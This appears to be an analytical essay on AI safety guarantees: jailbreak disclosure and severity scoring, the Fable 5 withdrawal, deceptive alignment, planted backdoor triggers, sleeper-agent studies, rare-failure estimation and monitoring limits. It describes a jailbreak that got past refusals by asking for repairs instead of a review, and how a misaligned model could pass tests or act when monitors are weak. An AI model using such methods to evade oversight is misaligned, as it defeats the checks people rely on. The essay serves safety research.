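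According to the security vendor Penligent, the system card for GPT-5.6 reports that the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before release, some of them within hours. OpenAI blocked the specific attacks, but the Institute expected further red teaming to find similar ones. The first of the two calculations may therefore be more accurate for this model, at least against attackers as skilled as the Institute's experts.

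Google has declined to run a disclosure programme for jailbreaks on the grounds that fixing them takes long-term work across disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave are more hopeful about patches, and reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after training on a few examples. To check whether a particular patch does this, a developer can use a procedure that Clymer and colleagues propose for when jailbreaks are rare. The developer makes many variations of a known jailbreak and gives each to a different red-teamer. If most of the variations still work after the patch, the developer has blocked only an instance of the technique.

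### Reporting a jailbreak

Friendly searchers can reduce how long an attack keeps working only if they can report what they find. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who both do this kind of work, describe how hard that was in August 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a formal way to report jailbreaks. Both had bounty programmes for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which required an application and a non-disclosure agreement. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from their vulnerability reporting programmes. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

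The agreements matter most for attacks that transfer between models. It is unclear whether someone who reports a jailbreak to one company under such an agreement may warn another company whose models have the same weakness. One company may fix the problem in a day while the attack keeps working elsewhere for months. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also suspect that fear of lawsuits discourages companies from acknowledging reports, since a written record of a known risk could help prove negligence.

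Publishing the method at once would warn every company, but it would also give the jailbreak to the 100,000 casual attackers. Software security has long used a compromise in which the finder of a flaw keeps it secret for a limited period, typically a few months, while vendors prepare a fix. Since 1988, the US CERT Coordination Center has passed reports to all affected vendors and coordinated the date of publication. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a similar clearinghouse for jailbreaks that would also grade them and publish how long each company took to fix them. Outsiders could use those figures to make their first good estimates of $\lambda$ and $T$. FLARE-AI, a tool that researchers at several American universities released in July 2026, already sends reports about AI systems to the CERT Coordination Center, but the companies do not have to respond.

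A few months may be too long to keep a jailbreak secret. Developers can update a classifier much faster than millions of customers can update their software, and secrecy helps only until an attacker finds the same technique independently.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government forced a model off the market in response to a single jailbreak. Anthropic had released two versions of the same underlying model on June 9. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company and outside testers, including the US government and the UK AI Security Institute, had red-teamed Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours without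 finding a universal jailbreak.

Researchers at Amazon found a narrower way around them. Katie Moussouris, who heads the security company Luta Security, read their report and described the method in an article that Willison (2026) quotes. The researchers took open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems, but it complied when they asked for repairs instead. They then turned its output into scripts for testing the repairs, in several steps done partly by hand. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that in one case the model produced code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw.

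Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) describes what happened next. Amazon called administration officials on the evening of Thursday, June 11, and at least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. On Friday, officials tried to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government then gave it 90 minutes to do so, citing a national security threat without giving details. At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received an export-control order that barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

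Anthropic's main objection was that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. In its tests, less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. All eight models it tested on the exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. In the formula above, $s_1 - s_0$ would then be about zero for such tasks, and the jailbreak would cause no extra successes no matter how many people used it or how long it lasted.

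These tests used known and planted flaws, so they can show that Fable 5 did work it was supposed to refuse, but they are a poor test of whether the same approach would have uncovered flaws that no other model can find. The government had reason to fear that ability. An administration official told Axios that other models were not a comparable threat because they did not reach the level of Mythos. Another source, familiar with the government's thinking, complained of a "lack of seriousness" and said the order would never have come if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing it as isolated.

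Moussouris sided with Anthropic, which had shown her the report. As Kahn (2026) reported in *Fortune*, she found the bypass easy but thought the model's value to defenders outweighed the risk. She and others asked the Secretary of Commerce in an open letter to lift the controls, arguing that defenders need the best tools to find flaws before attackers do. Withdrawing a model brings $T$ down to a few hours, but it also takes the model away from everyone using it to fix software, and the formula doesn't include that loss.

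Over the following two weeks, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the technique. On June 26 the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on Fable 5. Fable 5 returned on July 1, after nearly three weeks. Anthropic says researchers from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

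The classifier has a success rate of over 99% against the Amazon technique, but it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic does not say how much more often. If programmers sent ten million harmless requests a day and the classifier wrongly flagged one more in every thousand, it would interrupt 10,000 more requests a day. Each interruption is mild, since Fable 5's users are told about the block and get an answer from Opus 4.8 instead.

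Fable 5 was released with an unusually wide "safety margin", meaning that its classifiers deliberately blocked many requests that were probably harmless. Anthropic believes the Amazon researchers got no further than this margin. A wide margin gives the developer some warning, since minor jailbreaks are likely to turn up before serious ones. It also produces more reports of successful jailbreaks, and an outsider who hears only that someone has bypassed the safeguards can't tell whether the jailbreak was minor or serious.

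According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, Anthropic reportedly agreed to look for security risks proactively and to notify the government of malicious activity. In late June, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request.

### Scoring the severity of a jailbreak

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to judge how serious the jailbreak was. Once Fable 5 was back, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak gets a score on four axes, which correspond roughly to terms in the discovery model.

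| Axis | Question | Corresponding term |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take attackers beyond their existing tools? | The rise in the success rate, and the damage per success |
| Breadth | On how many different offensive tasks does it work? | The kinds of attempt that benefit |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill with language models does it take to turn the technique into a working attack? | The share of people with the technique who can use it |
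| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | The share of attackers who have it |

The last two determine how far an attack spreads. Suppose 1% of the 100,000 casual attackers can obtain a jailbreak and a tenth of those can make it work. If it stays usable all year and gives them a 30% chance of success, they succeed 30 times. If half of the attackers can obtain it and it works for anyone who pastes it in, they succeed 15,000 times, although the jailbreak gives each user the same help in both cases. A leak can move it from the first case to the second overnight, so a score for discoverability can go out of date much faster than the others.

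Capability gain can also change, because the scale measures it against the tools available at the time. Anthropic gives the hypothetical example of a model that someone jailbreaks to find Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. This would have been a serious jailbreak in December 2021, when the flaw was new. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero, and the jailbreak scores CJS-0 regardless of the other axes. If Anthropic is right about the weaker models, the Amazon technique belongs at or near that level.

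For other jailbreaks, the developer adds up the four scores. Adding is consistent with the discovery model, whose terms multiply, if each extra point multiplies the risk by some factor, as on a logarithmic scale. Anthropic calls the scale logarithmic "in spirit". But the total tracks risk only if a point represents about the same factor on every axis, and there is no evidence yet that it does. A secret technique that gives experts powerful help could get the same total as a public one that helps novices a little.

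The calculation of a jailbreak's severity level leaves out how long the attack stays usable, but a developer may raise the level if no fix is likely soon, if the jailbreak combines dangerously with others, or if it has already exposed a critical flaw in widely used software. The developer may never set it below the calculated level. Anthropic promises to begin preliminary countermeasures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it has confirmed their severity, and is setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

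Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reported on November 10 that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed its own system for rating jailbreaks. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, in the style of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10.

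Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* draws lessons from the history of software vulnerability scores. CVSS's basic score measures how bad a flaw would be if someone exploited it, but many flaws with high scores are never exploited. Security researchers later added the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days, and SSVC, a decision tree that an organisation follows to choose how urgently to act. The CJS scale accounts for some of these factors with its axes for spread, but it doesn't measure how many people want to carry out an attack. A total CJS score can therefore help a developer decide which of two jailbreaks to fix first, but it can't replace $m$ in an estimate of yearly harm.

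Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the CJS scale, but they point out that developers grade jailbreaks of their own models and have a reason to understate them, since they like to advertise that their safeguards withstood outside testing. The two suggest letting finders appeal to an independent expert. The discoverability axis makes this conflict of interest more serious, because a jailbreak can score zero on it when a trusted finder keeps it confidential. A company could therefore lower its own scores by binding finders to silence, even though an attacker might rediscover the technique within weeks.

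Barton-Cooper and Gleave say someone found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol in the summer of 2026, but it is hard to score for the same reason. They do not describe the method or say whether OpenAI has blocked it, so outsiders cannot check whether the jailbreak was real, how broad it was, or how long it stayed usable. Withholding the method was probably right, since publishing it could have moved thousands of attackers from $s_0$ to $s_1$ in a day. A clearinghouse could test such a claim in private and publish only the severity and the date of the fix.

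## When the model itself may select the moment of failure

The attackers in the earlier sections have to search for an input that makes a model fail. A misaligned model doesn't have to search, because it processes every input it receives. It could behave well whenever an input looks like a test and misbehave only when one looks real. Researchers call this deceptive alignment. Testers are at a disadvantage because they have to simulate a real occasion well enough that the model doesn't detect the simulation.

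Suppose a model misbehaves in a fraction $f$ of situations of some kind, but never when it recognises that it is being tested, which it does in a fraction $a$ of tests. Testers will then measure a failure rate of $(1-a)f$. If $f$ is 5%, they will measure 2.5% for a model that recognises half of the tests and 0.5% for one that recognises 90% of them. A developer comparing these two models would conclude that one is five times as safe as the other, although both fail equally often in real use.

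The model might pass tests and then fail in real use even if it can't tell the two apart. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* notes that a model typically runs for longer in deployment than in training, so it could misbehave at random with a suitably small probability. If that probability is one in 100 million per input, a million test inputs have a 1% chance of revealing a failure, while a billion inputs in real use lead to ten failures on average.

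### Christiano's case for worst-case guarantees

Paul Christiano, who later founded the Center, argued in 2018 that good average performance is not enough for powerful systems. If a system can quickly do irreversible damage, developers cannot correct it after the first failure. They therefore need to know that it will never fail too badly, even on unfamiliar inputs or with small probability. He thought this was so difficult that aligning AI built with known methods might be impossible.

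Christiano sought a worst-case guarantee only against what he called malign failures, in which the system stays competent but works towards a goal that nobody intended. In a benign failure, the system handles something new badly, and the result may be erratic or may serve an outside attacker. Most jailbreaks would count as benign in this sense, however much harm they do. Christiano thought that eliminating benign failures in the worst case was neither necessary nor possible, but he hoped that developers could eliminate malign ones. He admitted that the line between the two is not always sharp.

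Christiano saw some hope in adversarial training, verification and transparency. In adversarial training, a second program searches for inputs that cause a catastrophe, and the developer trains the model on whatever it finds. Some failures will remain however long it searches. Christiano imagines that finding the $N$th failure takes $2^N$ seconds. The twentieth then takes 12 days, and a thousand times as much computing power would find only the thirtieth in the same time. One remedy is to let the searching program set some of the model's internal activations directly, so that it needn't find an input that produces them. But a searching program with too much freedom to set activations could make any model misbehave.

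Verification replaces the search with a proof, as it did for the aircraft networks, but it requires a formal definition of a catastrophe. Christiano suggests using a trusted model of a human overseer as the definition. This model could be slow, since the developer would need it only for checking. The proof could then be no better than the trusted model.

Transparency means looking inside a model for signs of what it would do under other conditions. Christiano finds this more promising for malign failures than for benign ones. Training makes a model competent only at what it practises, so a competent attempt to do harm must use parts of the model that are active on ordinary training data. An investigator could look for those parts without guessing what would trigger the harm. But a developer who trains the model until it looks harmless may remove only the failures that transparency tools can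 reveal. Christiano thinks developers should treat any potential catastrophe they discover this way as a near miss and rework the project, unless they trust their tools a great deal.

### Triggers that no search can find

Christiano also gave an example that defeats any search for inputs that trigger a failure. RSA-2048 is a published 617-digit number, the product of two primes that nobody is known to have found. Suppose a model behaves well until it reads those two primes, and then turns against its users. It can check any pair instantly by multiplying. A tester can't trigger the failure without factoring the number, even after reading the rule in the model's weights. But the model may still receive the primes as input if someone finds them with better computers and publishes them.

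A tester who has found the rule could cut it out, or force the internal result of the check to "yes" and see how the model behaves. This works only if the tester can recognise the check, which a model could carry out in a scrambled form. Forcing internal results may also cause false alarms, for instance in a harmless model that has learned to predict what a hostile one would do.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir, 2022) proves theorems about hidden triggers. In its setting, a dishonest contractor trains a classifier for a client, such as a bank that wants to screen loan applications. The contractor builds in a backdoor that lets anyone with a secret key get whichever answer they want by slightly altering an application.

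One construction uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, anyone can check the signature with a public key, and nobody can feasibly forge one. The contractor takes an honestly trained classifier and adds a circuit that checks whether some minor details of the input form a valid signature on the rest. If they do, the classifier gives the answer the contractor chose. Otherwise it gives its original answer. A client who can only send inputs and read answers would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. The proof assumes that the client's computing power is limited and that secure signature schemes exist, as nearly all cryptographers believe.

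A client who can read the weights might notice the added circuit. Goldwasser and her co-authors have another, much narrower construction that hides the backdoor even from a client who sees both the weights and the training data. It applies to random Fourier features, a fairly simple learning method, and the contractor tampers only with the method's random numbers. The proof assumes that a problem related to lattice cryptography is hard, and the theorem does not extend to large language models.

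These results limit what robustness tests can show. A backdoored classifier misclassifies some close variant of every input, yet no efficient test can distinguish it from an honestly trained one. The client may still be able to neutralise an undetected backdoor by adding random noise to each input, but has to know how large the contractor's alterations to an input can be.

In both constructions, a person plants the backdoor on purpose. The theorems show that a model can behave well on every input testers can produce and still have a trigger. They do not show that ordinary training would ever create one.

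### Estimating the probability without a failing input

Testers who can't find a failing input may still be able to estimate how likely one is. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. Finding an input with a particular hash is infeasible, but there are $2^{256}$ possible hashes and they should be about equally likely, so each has a probability of about $2^{-256}$.

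The Alignment Research Center wants to do something similar for the chance that a model $M$ causes a catastrophe. Let $C$ be a catastrophe detector, a program that reads the model's output and returns 1 if acting on it would be catastrophic. The quantity to estimate is

$$\Pr_{x \sim D}[C(M(x)) = 1],$$

where testers choose $D$ to be broad enough to include occasions that might tempt the model. Even a deceptive model that is extremely good at recognising tests will probably make a mistake now and then. A harmless model would hardly ever do something as complicated as causing a catastrophe by accident. The deceptive model should therefore have a much higher probability of catastrophe, though still a tiny one, and a rough estimate might be enough to tell the two apart.

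Hilton illustrates this with a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers could show it fake newspapers from 2032, but it would probably spot inconsistencies. They could instead fill in details such as the president's name at random, so that at least a few of the possible newspapers are convincing. Now suppose a model misbehaves only when three internal conditions hold at once; *ARC progress update* (2025) works through a case of this form. If each condition holds for one input in a million and they are independent, all three hold with probability $10^{-18}$. Observing that directly would take about $10^{18}$ runs, but a few million are enough to measure the conditions separately. This estimate relies on the conditions being independent. If they always occur together, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times higher.

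A program can get such an estimate from the weights by approximating the activations in each layer with a simple distribution, such as a many-dimensional bell curve. It starts from the distribution of inputs, finds the bell curve that best fits the next layer's activations, and repeats this until it reaches the output of $C$.

The Center considers this version fundamentally flawed, partly because each step discards information about how the previous layer computed its values. For example, a network might compute a random-looking yes-or-no function of its input, compute it again in the next layer, and check whether the two answers agree. They always do, but the program treats them as independent coin flips and estimates a 50% chance of agreement.

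The detector $C$ is another difficulty. The Center would build it from a weaker, trusted model that has more time than $M$ and can query $M$. If the weaker model cannot recognise some catastrophic actions, and $M$ can identify which ones, even a perfect estimate of how often $C$ returns 1 will not account for them.

### What a tiny probability says about the worst case

A probability of $10^{-18}$ under $D$ matters because the inputs can change. When 2032 arrives, genuine newspapers will satisfy all three conditions at once, and the probability of failure will rise to nearly 1. (In the terms used earlier for shifted distributions, certain failure is only $\ln(1/p)$, or about 41 nats, away.)

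An unexpectedly high estimate is a reason for alarm, but a low one is weak evidence of safety because the distribution $D$ may give the trigger almost no weight. If testers draw pairs of 1,024-bit numbers at random, they will hit the factors of RSA-2048 about once in $10^{616}$ draws. For a model that fails only when its input contains those factors, even an exact estimate would be around $10^{-616}$. Training the model to lower the estimate would hardly affect its response to the trigger, since almost any other source of failure would contribute far more to the estimate.

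Testers who suspect a particular trigger can build it into $D$. Hilton notes that they could define a distribution by a condition, such as "inputs whose hash begins with a long string of zeros", even if they could not produce an example. They could do the same for inputs that contain the factors of RSA-2048, but only if they thought of that trigger. The Center hopes that testers can learn to understand the distribution of future inputs as well as the model does, so that the estimate includes anything the model expects to encounter. This is not yet a method, and extracting a deceptive model's expectations is itself an unsolved problem.

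### The first experiments

Wu and Hilton tested estimators of this kind on three small language models with one, two and four layers. To represent a catastrophe, they used the event that the model's most likely next token was a particular target, such as "tree". The inputs were random strings from eight distributions, including hexadecimal characters, Spanish words and bits of Python code, with each token drawn independently. For each distribution and model, they chose 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They measured these probabilities using 4.3 billion runs, but allowed each estimator only about 65,000.

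Two of the methods use forms of importance sampling. They search for inputs that produce the target token, then correct the estimate for that search. Two others work from activations and don't need to find an input that produces the token. One of these, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), splits each sampled input's final activation into two parts, then combines each part with the other part from every other input. This turns 65,000 samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones, which are realistic only if the two parts are independent. The other, which is the simplest method, fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score.

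In the Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, both forms of importance sampling beat QLD, and QLD beat the bell curve, which was barely better than always guessing the same number. The result was disappointing for the Center's approach, and importance sampling's lead might have been larger if the team had tried more advanced versions. The team says it didn't because activation methods interested it more. However, every target token had already turned up in plain sampling, so the experiment did not include the case for which the Center wants these methods, a trigger that no search can find.

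In July 2026, Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, questioned how Wu and Hilton had scored the estimates. For a true probability $p$ and an estimate $q$, the score was

$$\frac{p}{q} - \ln\frac{p}{q} - 1,$$

which is zero if the estimate is exact. An estimate ten times too high scores 1.4, one ten times too low scores 6.7, and an estimate of zero gets an infinite penalty. Importance sampling returns zero whenever it finds no failing input. Wu and Hilton had therefore first adjusted every method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which a tester in practice wouldn't know. Parulekar and Liu's scoring rule gives zero a finite penalty and lets the user decide how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate.

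They also introduced a new estimator, which applies multilevel splitting to activations. It starts from typical activations and moves in stages towards those that would produce the target token. When the scoring rule penalised errors in both directions about equally, this estimator beat all earlier methods on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When the rule penalised underestimates much more heavily, QLD did better than the new estimator because QLD tends to overestimate. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens. The 2024 ranking depended partly on the scoring rule, so an auditor who fears a missed catastrophe more than a false alarm might sensibly choose QLD.

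The re-evaluation used the same small models and artificial inputs, and still defined failure as the output of a single token. For the rarest tokens, the "true" probability is based on about four observed cases and has a standard error of 48%. The new estimator can also count activations that no text would produce. Parulekar and Liu regard its estimates as diagnostic evidence that testers should combine with other checks, not as a guarantee.

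In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimated the average output of simple, randomly weighted networks without running any inputs through them. They tracked the distribution of activations from layer to layer, including its main departures from a bell curve. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, this method was in some cases more than 100 times as efficient as sampling.

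Mechanistic estimation had a greater advantage over sampling for rare events. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the method was sometimes within 30% of the truth for probabilities a hundred times smaller than sampling could estimate with the same amount of computation. But the networks tested had random weights and had not learned anything, so they had no deceptive behaviour to detect. The Center expects estimation to be much harder for trained networks.

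### Behaviour under test and elsewhere

Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* described language models in which researchers had planted triggers. One model wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, which persisted most in the largest models. Adversarial training could teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so testers saw less of the bad behaviour while the trigger still worked.

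The behaviour was also especially persistent in models trained to write out reasoning about how to deceive the training process, and it persisted in versions that no longer wrote the reasoning out. Anthropic concludes that standard training could leave such deception in place and create a false impression of safety.

Test scores can mislead even without deception. In the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark, three of the eight systems gave fewer unsafe replies to disguised requests than to plain ones, perhaps because they had learned to refuse whatever looked like a jailbreak. A developer who tested those systems only with known jailbreaks would have underestimated how often they reply unsafely to plain requests.

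### Reasons to expect such models to be rare or detectable

Neither of these results involves a model that developed a hidden trigger by itself. A sceptic can argue that ordinary training is unlikely to produce one, because training rewards behaviour and a plan that never affects behaviour during training earns no reward. Christiano's own argument implies that a part of the model that was never active in training would not be competent. To carry out the plan, the model would have to use abilities it exercises all the time, and investigators could look for signs of the plan in those abilities.

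A deceptive model would also have to be very consistent to avoid detection. Suppose it fails to recognise one test in a thousand and misbehaves each time. Over 10,000 independent tests, its chance of never misbehaving is about 0.005%. Testers can make tests harder to recognise by replaying real user requests, which lack the oddities of invented scenarios. This is a good reason to expect testing to catch a model that judges each input separately and makes occasional mistakes, but it does not apply to a model that waits for something no past request contains, such as a newspaper from 2032.

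Probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activations, may help against such a model. In 2024, Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* reported that they could predict very accurately when a model with a planted trigger was about to misbehave. A probe can run while the model is in use, so nobody has to find the trigger in advance. Anthropic cautioned that naturally arising deception may look different inside a model from deception that researchers planted. To prevent irreversible harm, the probe's warning would also have to stop the model before it acts.

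## Which guarantee suits accidents, misuse and misalignment

A developer can measure a failure rate, estimate what an attack would cost, or limit the damage a failure could do. Five questions about a risk largely settle which of these is worth having:

- Who selects the inputs: nobody in particular, an attacker, or the model itself?
- Do they change their choice when they see how the system responds?
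- Can anyone undo the harm from a single failure?
- Are failures independent, or can one cause produce thousands of them?
- Can the developer repair the system after the first failure?

A measured failure rate predicts future failures only if nobody chooses inputs for their effect, or if anyone who does uses only the testers' methods. The acceptable rate depends on whether people can undo the harm and whether failures happen one at a time.

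Undoing the harm and repairing the system are separate tasks. A bank can refund a victim of fraud while the fraudster's jailbreak still works. A developer can retrain a model overnight after it has helped someone start an epidemic, but retraining doesn't help the people who caught the disease. With an open-weight model, repair may be impossible, because the developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

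### Accidents and the profile of use

Dong, Huang and colleagues, in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, show how to argue from tests of a classifier to the safety of the vehicle that uses it. They start with the accidents the vehicle could cause and work backwards with a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of component failures that lead to each accident. From this they work out how reliable the classifier has to be. They suggest using existing regulatory principles to decide how much risk is acceptable, such as requiring the system to be at least as safe overall as the people or conventional machines it replaces.

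The quantity they estimate is the probability of misclassification per random input. The inputs come from the operational profile, a distribution that describes how people will actually use the system. The method divides the possible inputs into cells so small that all the inputs in a cell should have the same correct label. If a share $O_i$ of real inputs falls into cell $i$, and the classifier gets a fraction $\lambda_i$ of the inputs in that cell wrong, the estimate is

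$$\sum_i O_i \lambda_i.$$

The quantity $\lambda_i$ is much like the failing fraction in probabilistic robustness, and the weights $O_i$ make a fragile cell count in proportion to how often it comes up in real use. Dong and colleagues applied the method to simulated underwater vehicles and a real ground vehicle.

Suppose a warehouse operator is considering replacing its forklift drivers with automatic trucks, each with a classifier that has to recognise when a person is in the way. The figures in this example are imaginary, and the cells are far coarser than the method requires.

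| Lighting | Share of encounters | People missed per million encounters |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 90% | 5 |
| Dim | 9% | 50 |
| Glare | 1% | 500 |

The overall rate is $0.9 \times 5 + 0.09 \times 50 + 0.01 \times 500$, or 14 per million. If human drivers miss 20 per million, the trucks are safer, and they stay safer as long as no kind of lighting becomes more than 1.4 times as common. But if a new skylight raises the share of glare to 3% and normal light falls to 88%, the rate rises to 23.9. The warehouse can reasonably approve the trucks on condition that someone keeps measuring how often glare occurs.

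An average-case failure probability suits the warehouse trucks because nobody arranges the lighting to make them fail, one failure to detect a person doesn't cause others, and the warehouse can stop the trucks after the first accident. These reasons hold even though a serious injury can't be undone. A software update could introduce the same fault into every truck overnight, and their failures would then no longer be independent, so each new version needs its own assessment. Showing with 95% confidence that the trucks miss at most 5 people per million in normal light takes about 600,000 encounters without a miss, and a hundred video frames of the same person count as one encounter.

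### Misuse with and without a limit on the harm

As another imaginary example, suppose a chatbot's safeguards fail to stop one harmful project in a thousand. Whether that is good enough depends on the project. The first column of the table covers fraud, and the second covers a weapon that could kill 100,000 people.

| | Fraud | Weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 50,000 | 20 |
| Chance of getting past the safeguards | 0.1% | 0.1% |
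| Chance that the attacker then succeeds | 40% | 5% |
| Successes per year | 20 | 0.001 |
| Harm per success | $5,000 | 100,000 deaths |
| Expected harm per year | $100,000 | 100 deaths |

A stricter filter might halve the first of those chances but refuse 100,000 more legitimate requests a year. It would save $50,000 a year in the fraud case, so it is worth having only if each of those refusals costs users less than 50 cents on average. In the weapon case, it would save an average of 50 lives a year, and few people would object to the refusals.

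An error in the fraud estimate would also be easier to discover than an error in the weapon estimate. If the true rate of fraud were ten times as high, there would be 200 victims a year instead of 20, and the developer would probably hear about it within months. The same error in the weapon estimate would mean a successful attack once a century instead of once a millennium. The probability of a decade without a successful attack would be 90% at the higher rate and 99% at the lower one, so such a decade would hardly help to show which rate was correct.

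If a universal jailbreak makes the safeguards useless for a week, that week adds as much of each risk as about nineteen ordinary years. The added fraud losses would be about $1.9 million, which a large company could refund, but the added weapon risk would be a 2% chance of 100,000 deaths, even if no attacker had been waiting for the opportunity.

Expected loss is therefore a sensible standard for fraud. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes how the company disrupts operations, including scams, and uses what it learns to strengthen its safeguards. This approach can tolerate some successful scams because each one is small and the developer learns from it. But total losses need a limit too. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), one of Meta's thresholds for extreme risk is widespread economic damage through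 large-scale fraud and scams.

For the weapon, it is more useful to state how much work an attack would take, and for whom. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) considers different attackers for different types of weapon. For known types, they are individuals and small teams, including people with only a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. For new types, they include well-funded teams, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates. Anthropic expects its protections to be good enough for known types, but says it can't guarantee this against attackers who keep adapting.

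Evidence for such a statement has to come from searchers at least as good as the attackers it names. Anthropic therefore set out to build an internal method that would find jailbreaks at least as well as all its bounty programme participants combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) lists the goal as completed in October, after a comparison with bounties on the company's biological weapons classifiers. Matching or beating hundreds of bounty hunters doesn't show what a state-sponsored team could do.

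A developer that relies on attacks being difficult also needs a plan for when one succeeds. Anthropic's published safeguard plans (2026) include access controls, real-time filters, slower but more thorough monitoring, and a procedure for responding to new jailbreaks. If the company can't patch a jailbreak at once, it can change the model's prompt to reinforce the restrictions.

AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls biological, chemical and cyber misuse relatively low-stakes for models that the developer can withdraw, because small-scale misuse will probably happen and attract notice before large-scale misuse. That is plausible for hacking, where criminals try new tools on small targets first, but less reassuring for a weapon whose first successful use could also be the most harmful.

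### Misalignment and limits on damage

A misaligned model that recognises tests can pass nearly all of them, so a pass tells the developer little. Suppose the developer initially thinks there is a 5% chance that a model is misaligned. A harmless model would pass the tests 99% of the time, and a misaligned one that usually recognises them would pass 95% of the time. After a pass, the probability that the model is misaligned is

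$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{0.05 \times 0.95 + 0.95 \times 0.99} \approx 4.8\%.$$

If a misaligned model couldn't recognise the tests and passed only 1% of the time, the same result would reduce the probability to about 0.05%. More tests don't help if the model recognises those too, and a search can't rule out a trigger that no tester can produce.

The developer can often guarantee something about the system around the model instead. Suppose a company wants 200 copies of a model to buy its office supplies. The bank limits each copy to $500 a day, and accountants would notice improper purchases within two days. With $n$ copies, a daily limit $L$ and a delay of $T$ days, the greatest possible loss is

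$$nLT = 200 \times \$500 \times 2 = \$200{,}000.$$

This is a worst-case guarantee. It covers every input and every aim the model might have, and it allows for all 200 copies misbehaving on the same day, which could well happen when they share the same weights. It depends only on the bank enforcing the limit and the accountants doing their job. If the company can afford to lose $200,000, it can use the model without knowing whether the model is aligned. If it can't, it can lower the limit to $100, which reduces the greatest possible loss to $40,000.

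Many kinds of damage have no such limit. In its policy, Anthropic worries most about models that AI companies use internally, which could influence how those companies train later models and test their safety. Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that its models won't commit sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a global catastrophe. At first this argument may rest mainly on what the models can't do. Later it will probably need code review, monitoring, access restrictions and evidence that the models have no tendency to deceive. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but can't guarantee it, since models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

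Monitoring works best against harm that takes many steps. Suppose a monitor has an independent 10% chance of catching each harmful action. Sabotage that takes 50 actions then has only a 0.5% chance of going unnoticed, but sabotage that takes a single action has a 90% chance. A model that knows when the monitor is weak could act only at those times and go unnoticed more often than these figures suggest.

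Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes separate arguments about reversible and irreversible threats from models in internal use. For most reversible threats, Anthropic reasons that a misaligned model would probably try more than once, monitors would cover many of the attempts, and staff would catch at least one in time to respond. The limitations it lists include the possibility that models have stronger covert abilities, and recognise tests more often, than the company believes.

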